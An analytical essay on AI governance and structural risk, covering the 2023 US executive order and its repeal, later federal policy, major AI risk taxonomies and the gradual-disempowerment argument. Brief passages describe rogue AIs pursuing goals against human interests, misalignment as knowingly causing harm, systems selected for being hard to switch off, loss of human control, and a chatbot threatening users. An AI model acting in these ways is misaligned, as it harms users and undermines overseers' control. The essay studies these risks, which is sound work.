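Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days, so officials could learn about the capacity to train a large model before anyone used it. The reporting duty gave the government no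 power to stop a training run or a release.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have to report any training run above the threshold that they planned to carry out in the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It justified the rule on the grounds that defence manufacturers would need models that were reliable and hard to sabotage. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order.

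### The societal provisions

Six other sections dealt with AI's effects on society and the government's own conduct:

- **Competition.** Agencies working on AI policy had to use their existing powers to promote competition, including by addressing "concentrated control of key inputs". The order set no deadline for this. It only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, to consider new rules.
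- **Workers.** The president's Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to report on AI and the labour market. The Labor Department had the same time to report on help for displaced workers and to publish principles for employers, which employers were free to ignore.
- **Civil rights.** The attorney general had to coordinate the enforcement of existing discrimination law and report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing and predictive policing. Other departments had to write guidance or plans on welfare benefits, the screening of tenants, and hiring by federal contractors.
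- **Consumers.** The order encouraged independent regulators to consider using their powers against fraud, discrimination and risks to financial stability. The health department had to draw up a strategy and set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI.
- **Privacy.** The White House budget office had to review the personal data that agencies buy from brokers and ask the public how to improve privacy assessments. Other agencies had to fund research and write technical guidelines.
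- **Federal use of AI.** The budget office had 150 days to issue guidance to agencies. It had to require a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety, such as checks for discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. National security systems were exempt.

The reporting duty applied directly to AI developers, while the societal provisions mostly told agencies to study a problem, write advice or enforce existing laws. This difference gives the eclipse claim some support, but it also has a legal explanation. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns national defence, and the order cited no comparable law for requiring employers to report AI's effects on wages.

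Some of the order's societal provisions did not concern structural risk. If a landlord's software rejects tenants unfairly, for example, the landlord can stop using it. The provisions on competition, financial stability and the labour market come closer, because they concern conditions that no single company controls. None of the order's provisions dealt with the pressure on AI developers to release models before their rivals do.

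### What agencies had delivered

In October 2024, six days before the presidential election, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that agencies had completed more than one hundred actions on schedule. This was the administration's assessment of its own work, and it counted published documents as achievements whether or not they had changed anyone's behaviour. However, companies had sent the Commerce Department their safety test results and their plans for training powerful models, so the reporting duty had worked at least once.

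The labour-market study came closest to a structural analysis. In *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Council of Economic Advisers used a government database that rates how important 41 activities are in each occupation. It judged 16 of these activities highly exposed to AI. An occupation's exposure is the average importance of those 16 activities minus the average importance of the other 25, both measured in standard deviations from the typical occupation. For example, a job scores 1.2 if its exposed activities are 0.9 standard deviations more important than usual and its other activities are 0.3 standard deviations less important.

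Exposure alone does not show whether AI will replace a worker or help one, so the Council also measured how difficult the exposed activities are in each job, assuming that AI can take over the easy ones more cheaply. The first results came out in March 2024. Fox Business reported in *10% of US workers in roles with high exposure to AI* that about 20 percent of American workers were in highly exposed occupations, and that about half of those were potentially vulnerable because their jobs had low requirements.

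The July report also found that employment was already growing more slowly in the vulnerable occupations than in exposed occupations with higher requirements. The Council could not tell how much of this difference was due to AI rather than earlier computer technology. The evidence therefore shows which workers might need help, but it does not show that AI had begun to displace them.

The Labor Department published eight principles for employers in May 2024 and a longer set of best practices that October. Acting secretary Julie Su wrote in the introduction to the department's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-Being* that human agency would determine how AI is used and for whose benefit. But the practices are non-binding, as Wang, Kelley and Young explain in *DOL Issues Guidance on AI and Worker Well-Being Best Practices*. An employer who followed them at some cost would still have had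 to compete with employers who did not.

The Office of Management and Budget's memo on federal use of AI, M-24-10, had more force. It required agencies to test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. A second memo, M-24-18, covered buying AI. The federal government is the largest buyer in the American economy, so its purchasing terms could also influence what companies offer other customers.

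Some departments went further and made binding rules for private organisations. The health department required health-care providers to take steps to find and reduce discrimination when they use AI to help make decisions about care. This rule rests on a health-care statute, so revoking the executive order did not automatically cancel the rule.

The fact sheet reports the least progress on competition, the most clearly structural of the six subjects, and has no heading for it. The most closely related items are the purchasing memo, which was partly about keeping the market competitive, and a pilot programme that gave more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other resources.

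### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of the notes to the US Code. That lettering makes Biden's AI order the 59th of the 78 orders and memoranda that the new order revoked.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It ordered an action plan and an immediate review of everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy, according to *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary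 by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The rules on the government's own use of AI kept the most safeguards. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its two memos with M-25-21, on use, and M-25-22, on purchasing. Agencies must still have a chief AI officer. They must also still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor the results and give people a way to appeal. M-25-21 dropped the old memo's separate requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. That same month Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is when a practice disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate, as discriminatory software often does.

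The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan's goal is to win that race, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had treated competition of this kind as a source of risk.

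Yet the plan also continued the study of AI's effects on work. It told federal statistical agencies to use data they already collect to track AI's effects on jobs and wages, and told the Labor Department to pay for retraining and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which suggests work for the hub, explains that better measurement matters because some economists expect only modest near-term effects on employment, while others, along with several leading AI developers, warn of large ones within one to five years. The hub can help settle that disagreement, but it has no power to make employers or developers act on its findings.

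### Federal policy in late 2026

Federal policy returned to frontier models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a sharp change of direction. But the framework is voluntary (the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It focuses on cybersecurity and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the details in August but had still not published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

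A separate memo that June pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memo also called for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting their models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. Technology executives signed a separate accord the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating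 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

| Part of the 2023 order | Main form it took | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Binding duty on companies to report | Voluntary access for the government before release |
| Competition | General instruction to agencies | No direct successor; antitrust law still applies |
| Workers | Reports and voluntary principles | Measurement and retraining under the Action Plan |
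| Civil rights | Guidance, reports and some binding rules | No direct successor; low priority for disparate impact |
| Consumers | Encouragement to regulators, plans for health care | Existing law; the Action Plan told the FTC to review earlier AI investigations |
| Privacy | Reviews, research and technical guidelines | No direct successor; existing privacy law still applies |
| Federal use of AI | Binding rules for agencies | Binding rules for agencies, with less on discrimination |

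### What the repeal implies for the eclipse claim

In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The first complaint could apply to any duty on developers, and the second best fits the sections on civil rights and equity. These complaints explain the repeal better than the idea that model-centric rules crowded out the rest, because Trump removed the reporting duty and the societal provisions on the same day.

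The later sequence does not suggest crowding out either. The government issued new rules on federal use of AI in April 2025 and set the labour-market tasks in July, but did not request early access to frontier models until June 2026. The Commerce Department's institute for testing models kept working in the meantime under a new name, which makes the gap less significant.

The repeal does not settle whether crowding out happened earlier, while officials were drafting the order in 2023. The order required developers to report on their models but gave employers voluntary principles. Officials may have made this choice because the president's legal powers were limited, because they were more concerned about frontier models, or for both reasons. The text of the order is consistent with any of these explanations.

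The rules' legal form probably mattered more to their survival than whether they were about models or society. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also focus at least partly on frontier models, but legislatures passed them, and both were still in force in December 2026.

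## How later risk lists treat structural causes

Presidents and legislators can act only within their legal powers, which explains some of the omissions in their rules. Researchers who list AI risks don't face that limit, so their lists are a more direct test of whether people had stopped thinking about structural causes. Three influential lists come from the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the International AI Safety Report. These are a small sample. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) review many more in *The AI Risk Repository* and maintain a public database of the risks those lists contain.

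### Systemic safety in 2021

The Center for AI Safety's thinking goes back to a paper that Dan Hendrycks wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, before working at the Center. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided research on safe machine learning into four problems:

- Robustness means building models that withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks.
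- Monitoring means detecting malicious use and unexpected abilities.
- Alignment means giving models objectives that match human values.
- Systemic safety means reducing dangers in the setting where people use the models.

A footnote illustrates the differences with the example of a wet floor. Drying the floor faster with a fan is systemic safety, heeding a warning sign is monitoring, and being young enough to fall without serious injury is robustness.

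The argument for systemic safety resembles the one that nuclear strategists had made. Nuclear weapons are a reliable technology, yet misunderstandings and political turmoil nearly led to their use during the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore proposed using machine learning to make the setting safer. It could detect intruders in computer networks and repair insecure software, and it could give political leaders and military commanders forecasts and remind them of options they had overlooked. They warned that leaders might rely too much on such forecasts, or take more risks because of them.

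*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this idea of safety is wider than the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which focused on accidents. But the proposed remedies are still software. A minister could learn from a good forecast that a rival country is about to deploy an untested weapon, but would gain no power over the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that policy and governance would also be essential, and that they concentrated on technical work because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers.

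They cite competition in their introduction as a reason to do safety research early. They describe how Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and how two crashes then killed 346 people. AI companies and their regulators might come under similar pressure. Research could relieve some of it by making safe systems cheaper to build. If a thorough test takes a day instead of three months, a cautious company loses little by running it, but the pressure remains wherever safety still adds expense or delay.

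### The AI race

Two years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave competition its own category. It lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests. It came out in June, a month before the white paper on frontier regulation.

In the military version of the race, a leader might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If autonomy would prevent the defeat, a leader minimising expected loss will choose it unless extinction seems more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat (0.99 ÷ 0.10). A government that regards defeat as the end of its nation may not think extinction is that much worse. If its rival reasons the same way, both sides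 risk extinction and neither gains the advantage that was supposed to justify the risk.

Faster combat also gives each side more reason to take slow human commanders out of decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the danger to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. The market soon recovered, but a "flash war" between automated weapons could kill many people before anyone understood how it had started.

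Companies also race each other. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Within weeks the product's chatbot had threatened users. A Microsoft executive had written in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. The overview also describes the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. Ford had planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, while foreign manufacturers were taking its customers.

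These cases show that companies under pressure sometimes neglect safety, but not how often, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose cases that had ended badly. Competition also does not fully explain any single case, since a company's rivals face the same market and may still build a safer product.

The overview also contains a more ambitious claim, that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. Developers make many different AI systems, base new ones on those that succeed, and imitate their rivals' successes. A system that replaces more workers, or that customers find harder to switch off, may therefore spread faster. Hendrycks and colleagues call such traits "selfish", even if the system has no intentions. The mechanism is close to what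 Dafoe called value erosion, except that the competitors include AI systems as well as companies and states.

One objection is that developers choose which systems to build, as a dog breeder chooses which dogs to breed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that competition largely determines those choices. OpenAI began as a nonprofit but created a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which then decided that it had to sell products too. These examples are good evidence that competition changes how companies finance themselves, but weaker evidence that it will stop developers from selecting safe systems, particularly if a law makes unsafe ones unprofitable.

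### Organisations without rivals

Organisational risks can arise without competitive pressure. The space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely faded by the time the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax because of a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people, although the laboratory faced little competition.

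The overview's best AI example is a small incident at OpenAI. While tidying up some code, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. The model was supposed to learn to write helpful, uplifting text, but overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, such as outside testers, internal auditors and a chief risk officer, so that one layer catches what another misses. If four safeguards each independently miss 10 percent of dangerous faults, only one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the company spends 5 percent of its time rushing to meet a deadline, and each safeguard misses half of the faults during that time, about one fault in 310 gets through overall, roughly 32 times as many. A good safety culture matters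 because a shared pressure can weaken every layer at once.

The race is one source of such pressure. In one of the overview's fictional stories, a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards against hackers are too weak for a more capable model. A colleague answers that competitors have done much less. The company goes ahead, and terrorists eventually use one of its models to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

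Only the race clearly meets the 2019 test for a structural risk, which is whether the risk would persist if one actor behaved differently. A developer that slows down may just give less scrupulous rivals an advantage. A company with a poor safety culture, by contrast, can reform itself, so the risk looks structural only to an employee who cannot change the company, such as an engineer at Uber in 2018.

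### Causes and kinds of harm

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four categories as causes: intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal to the AI. They base the classification on a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and do not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. But "malicious use" and "rogue AIs" also describe kinds of catastrophe, because they identify who or what does the damage. "AI race" and "organisational risks" more often explain how a terrorist obtained a model or why a company released a system it could not control.

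The overview gives an example in which a race leads a company to save money on security, a model leaks, and somebody uses it to do harm. That disaster belongs under three of the four headings, so the headings cannot divide the total risk into separate shares. If a race contributed to six of ten imagined catastrophes, poor organisation to five, malicious people to four and rogue AIs to three, the counts would add up to 18 because some catastrophes would be counted more than once.

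This overlap helps explain the overview's strongest claim, that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". A race could be the most likely underlying cause even if a rogue AI were the immediate cause of most catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate any of these probabilities, so the claim is their judgement.

The race could also cause harm without a terrorist or a rogue AI. Companies might replace their workers with AI to keep up with competitors, until people depended on it so heavily that they no longer knew how to run their own society.

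The overview's remedies for the race would change conditions for everyone. They include safety rules that hold all developers to the same standard, international agreements that countries can verify, and eventually public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like the physics laboratory CERN. The overview came from a prominent safety organisation and gave competition its own category in the same summer that the white paper covered only misuse and accidents. It is therefore evidence against the eclipse claim as it applies to research.

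### Google DeepMind's four areas

In April 2025 Google DeepMind set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this purpose it had in mind AI that at least matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
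- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it.
- Structural risks: harm results from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

Misalignment and mistakes together roughly cover what the 2019 article called accidents. The paper's definition of structural risks repeats the 2019 test and extends it to AI systems as actors. The paper cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Dafoe is one of its 30 co-authors.

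DeepMind's researchers then set structural risks aside. They call these risks a "much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own solution, and consider them much harder for a developer to address because the solutions often require new norms or institutions. The paper has about 14 pages on addressing misuse, 38 on addressing misalignment and one on structural risks.

The complaint about the category's size arises partly from what the researchers put in it. Their examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to AI that makes it easier for a state to attack and deny responsibility. Some fit the definition badly. A dictator who uses AI for surveillance intends the result, and a different ruler might not do it. Whether people would owe anything to a conscious AI is a moral question that could arise even if only one such system existed. Common remedies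 would be easier to find for a narrower category. For instance, a binding safety standard could slow a race between developers whatever kind of model they were building.

By definition, one developer cannot remove a structural risk alone, but it can support common standards, and DeepMind's researchers accept this. They warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety, hope their paper will help build agreement on standards, and call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. They also expect some of their methods to help governments. If developers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, a regulator could require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

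The paper's discussion of its limitations shows why structural causes are difficult to set aside. If one developer protects its model against misuse and another does not, an attacker can switch to the weaker model. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks on four models but only 50 percent on a fifth, an attacker who knows this can use the fifth and succeed half the time, however much the other four improve. The paper makes a similar point about races, in which one developer's restraint "may not accomplish very much" if another goes ahead regardless. Both passages use the structural perspective to examine the two risks the paper concentrates on.

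*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes structural risks in two other ways that do not quite match its definition. A diagram defines them as cases "where no single agent is at fault". The paper's lead author, Rohin Shah, had objected in the 2023 debate with Krueger that the word "structural" suggests this absence of fault. But fault is a different test from the one in the paper's definition, as the example of the ten firms showed.

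According to a later passage, structural causes develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, "plenty of time" to counteract them. This fits a gradual loss of human influence better than the crash of 1987, which followed years of growing reliance on portfolio insurance but happened within a day. Time also helps little if nobody has a reason to act. Governments have had decades to deal with climate change, to which Krueger himself compares existential risk from AI.

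DeepMind's plan is a reasonable division of labour for a company that can test its own models but cannot write international law. The plan supports a limited version of the eclipse claim, because the researchers understood structural risk and defined it well but left reducing it to others they did not name.

### Three editions of an international report

Governments have commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI risks, which the participating countries, the EU and the UN agreed to support at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The interim report and the 2026 edition both leave the choice of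 policy to governments.

Both full editions divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds closely to misuse, and malfunctions correspond to accidents. In the 2026 edition, malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks correspond much more loosely to structural risks.

The 2025 edition defines systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". This is almost the reverse of the EU's definition, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes systemic risks to the widespread use of "highly capable" general-purpose AI across society and the economy.

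Both definitions concern how widely people use AI, while the 2019 test is whether one actor could remove the danger. A risk can therefore be structural without being systemic. If two armed forces use AI to find each other's missile launchers, the pressure to strike first may grow even though hardly anyone else uses the software. The reverse is also possible. The 2026 edition reports that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness. If one company ran nearly all of those apps, it could remove much of the harm by changing their design.

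### From six systemic risks to two

The 2025 edition covered six systemic risks, as listed in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of the report. The 2026 edition has sections on only two such risks, one of which is new. The last column of the table applies the 2019 test to each subject.

| Systemic risk | 2025 | 2026 | Would it persist if one actor behaved differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
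| Effects on the labour market | Included | Own section | Yes: an employer that keeps its staff may lose business to one that automates |
| Global divide in AI research | Included | No section | Mostly: one laboratory cannot change where the money and chips are |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Included | No section | Partly: many customers choose separately, but a dominant company could do a lot |
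| Environmental damage | Included | No section | Mostly: one company's savings do not reduce its rivals' energy use |
| Loss of privacy | Included | No section | Partly: a company can protect its own users, but may lose ground to those that exploit data |
| Copyright infringement | Included | No section | Partly: a developer can pay for its training data, but rivals that don't will have lower costs |
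| Loss of human autonomy | Not a separate heading | Own section | Partly: people can change their own habits, and large developers can change their products |

In a foreword, the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says the writers narrowed the report after "extensive consultation" to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He thinks careful analysis is especially valuable there because so much is uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including a new UN scientific panel on AI. The introduction adds that the report concentrates on the areas scientists understand least.

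A footnote confirms that the 2025 edition had a wider scope and also covered topics such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The footnote does not mention the research divide or market concentration. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the 2026 edition reviews "concentration of power", but no section has that title.

Avoiding duplication is a sensible reason to drop a subject, provided the other body covers it. A focus on the frontier of capabilities is a less convincing reason to drop market concentration, because the high cost of developing a leading system limits how many companies can compete at the frontier. The consequences of market concentration are also uncertain, so the subject seems to meet both of the report's criteria.

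Ignorance of structural risk probably doesn't explain the narrower coverage. Ben Bucknall, who had co-written the 2022 paper on AI as an existential risk factor, led a chapter. The writing group included Elizabeth Seger, who works on epistemic security, and Sam Manning, GovAI's labour economist. Dafoe and Whittlestone were among the informal reviewers. The narrower coverage also counts against a simple version of the claim that interest in structural risk has returned. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the best-known international assessment reduced its coverage of society-wide risks while other researchers were publishing on gradual disempowerment.

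### What the 2026 edition covers

The *International AI Safety Report*'s section on work covers a clearly structural subject. The 2025 edition forecast profound effects on the labour market if AI came to outperform people at many complex tasks. The 2026 edition found that economists still disagreed about whether new jobs would replace those lost. Evidence published before December 2025 showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

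The section on human autonomy covers whether AI makes people less able to reach informed decisions and carry them out. Some early studies suggest that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead to automation bias. Such studies measure effects on individuals, so they would not detect the collective harm in the example of the 101 voters.

Both full editions leave competition between developers off their lists of risks but discuss it under risk management. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, the 2025 edition recognised that competitive pressure leads companies to give risk management lower priority. The 2026 edition also notes that the pace of development can push companies to put speed first. The editions therefore explain why a company might skip a safeguard, but they do not assess competition itself in the way they assess cyberattacks or biological weapons.

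The critique's main complaint is that the 2025 edition concentrated on technical remedies, even though it acknowledged that technical tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. According to the critique, this is unsurprising, since such tests are not designed to examine the real-world setting. The 2026 edition partly addresses the complaint by devoting one of its five sections on risk management to making society more resilient, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for new threats. These measures limit the damage after something has gone wrong, and most would do little to slow a race.

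### The same problem under different headings

The three lists often include the same problem but put it in different places.

| Problem | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | International report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | A source of risk in its own right | A matter for governance, outside the paper's scope | An obstacle to managing risk |
| Automation of work | A result of the AI race | Structural risk, mainly as a lost sense of achievement | Systemic risk |
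| Growing dependence on AI | A result of the AI race | Structural risk | Systemic risk, as a threat to human autonomy |
| Lasting concentration of power | Mainly malicious use | Structural risk | No section of its own |

The choice of heading affects which remedies seem natural. Treating lasting concentration of power as malicious use suggests keeping dangerous tools away from the particular rulers or companies that would abuse them, while treating it as structural suggests strengthening the courts, elections and competing institutions that limit any ruler, including one whom nobody yet suspects. The two responses are compatible, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who discuss the problem mainly as malicious use, want both restricted access to the most dangerous models and strong checks and balances on whoever controls AI.

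## Gradual disempowerment

The International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025, counts loss of control as a malfunction. That same month, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, named after the process by which people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI systems did what their operators asked. They presented a shorter version, *Position*, at a leading machine learning conference that July. One co-author, David Krueger, had argued in 2023 that most existential risk from AI is structural.

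Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
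4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, humans will permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect events, which would be an existential catastrophe.

### Why institutions serve people

The argument centres on the implicit kind of influence. A company has to offer pay and conditions that people will accept, and a government that wants soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. Nobody designed these needs as safeguards, and people may not notice how much they depend on them until machines can do the work.

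No country has ever been able to do without its people, so the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, which fits the theory. But Parliament also gave the vote to many women, who had not been conscripted but had campaigned for decades. A government's need for people can strengthen their demands, but it may not be the only reason the government gives way.

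The claim that institutions serve people fairly well is also open to dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this finding, because their argument requires only that people have more influence now than they would if nobody needed their work. The danger might even be greater if institutions already ignore the public, since they would be slow to correct a further drift.

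### The economy

In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of gross domestic product, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does the work more cheaply, less income goes to workers, and they have less to spend. Companies then have more reason to produce what the owners of AI want, or what other automated companies need, such as chips and electricity.

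Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if their share of wealth and influence shrinks while they stay comfortable, and absolutely disempowered if they can no longer secure what they need. Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60, and AI then makes the economy ten times as large.

| Workers' share of the larger economy | Workers' income | Result |
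|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 200 | Much richer, with a third of their former share |
| 6 percent | 60 | As rich as before, with a tenth of their former share |
| 3 percent | 30 | Half as rich as before |

The table assumes stable prices. If automated companies outbid people for land and energy, workers could become poorer even in the first row. The table also leaves out income from property. Someone with a large pension fund might gain more from rising profits than they lose in wages, while someone with no savings would only lose. A falling labour share therefore shows directly that workers are losing influence, but it shows this of humans in general only if the owners of capital lose control too.

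Competition makes the process hard to stop. According to *Position*'s summary for general readers, decision-makers will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't. This is plausible for a company in a crowded market, but less so where customers prefer a human, as they may for childcare, or where the law requires one.

### The state

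Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens bargaining power. Suppose a government collects 100 units in tax, of which 80 depend on citizens' work, and the public threatens a general strike unless it receives a reform that costs 20. The government is better off paying 20 than losing 80. If AI companies later provide 90 of the 100 units, a strike threatens only 10, and the government is better off refusing. Automated police and armed forces would weaken the public's position further, because a government could suppress protests without human police or soldiers.

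Countries with large oil revenues are a partial precedent. Political scientists call them rentier states because they depend more on income from a resource than on taxes from their citizens' work. Some of these countries tend to develop worse institutions, or grow more slowly, than their wealth would suggest, which is known as the "resource curse". In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI. They argue that once AI does most of the valuable work, powerful people and institutions will have less reason to invest in everyone else.

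*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same analogy but exaggerates it, stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for public jobs, subsidies and free health care. Their citizens have little say in who governs them, but many live comfortably. The two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

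Norway shows that the resource curse is not inevitable. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, with a public fund that saves much of the revenue. Rich democracies might handle income from AI in the same way. But Norway still needed its citizens to run its ministries, hospitals and army, and capable AI could remove that need. The history of oil states is therefore not enough to predict how a democracy would behave if it needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour.

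The 2026 proposal to tax the tokens that AI models process has a related difficulty. The tax would be introduced before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens, and the money could support people who lose their jobs. But a state that relied on such a tax would be closer to a rentier state than one that relied on income tax, so the tax would replace citizens' income without replacing their bargaining power.

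### Culture

People have always made culture, passed it on and decided what to keep. AI now writes stories, songs and jokes, and some people treat a chatbot as a friend. Harmful ideas have usually spread only so far, because they needed people to repeat them. If AI systems produce much of what people read and also exchange material with each other, ideas could spread for reasons that have little to do with whether they help anyone.

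*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this kind of loss is harder to detect than a loss of income or political rights, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. People whose tastes have changed will feel they are getting what they want, and will have no reason to protest, boycott or vote against the new situation.

This is a serious problem for any remedy that relies on complaints, but it also makes the claim hard to test. Every generation's values differ from those of its grandparents, often for reasons people would endorse on reflection, and people could be satisfied with the result whether the change was healthy or a form of capture. Researchers could still compare similar communities that use AI more and less, or record what people say they value before they start using it. People also notice some cultural changes as they happen, as parents' worries about social media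 show.

### How the losses reinforce one another

People might try to use one system to defend their position in another, for example by voting for laws that protect human jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from automation would spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeeded, they would have more profit to spend on the next campaign.

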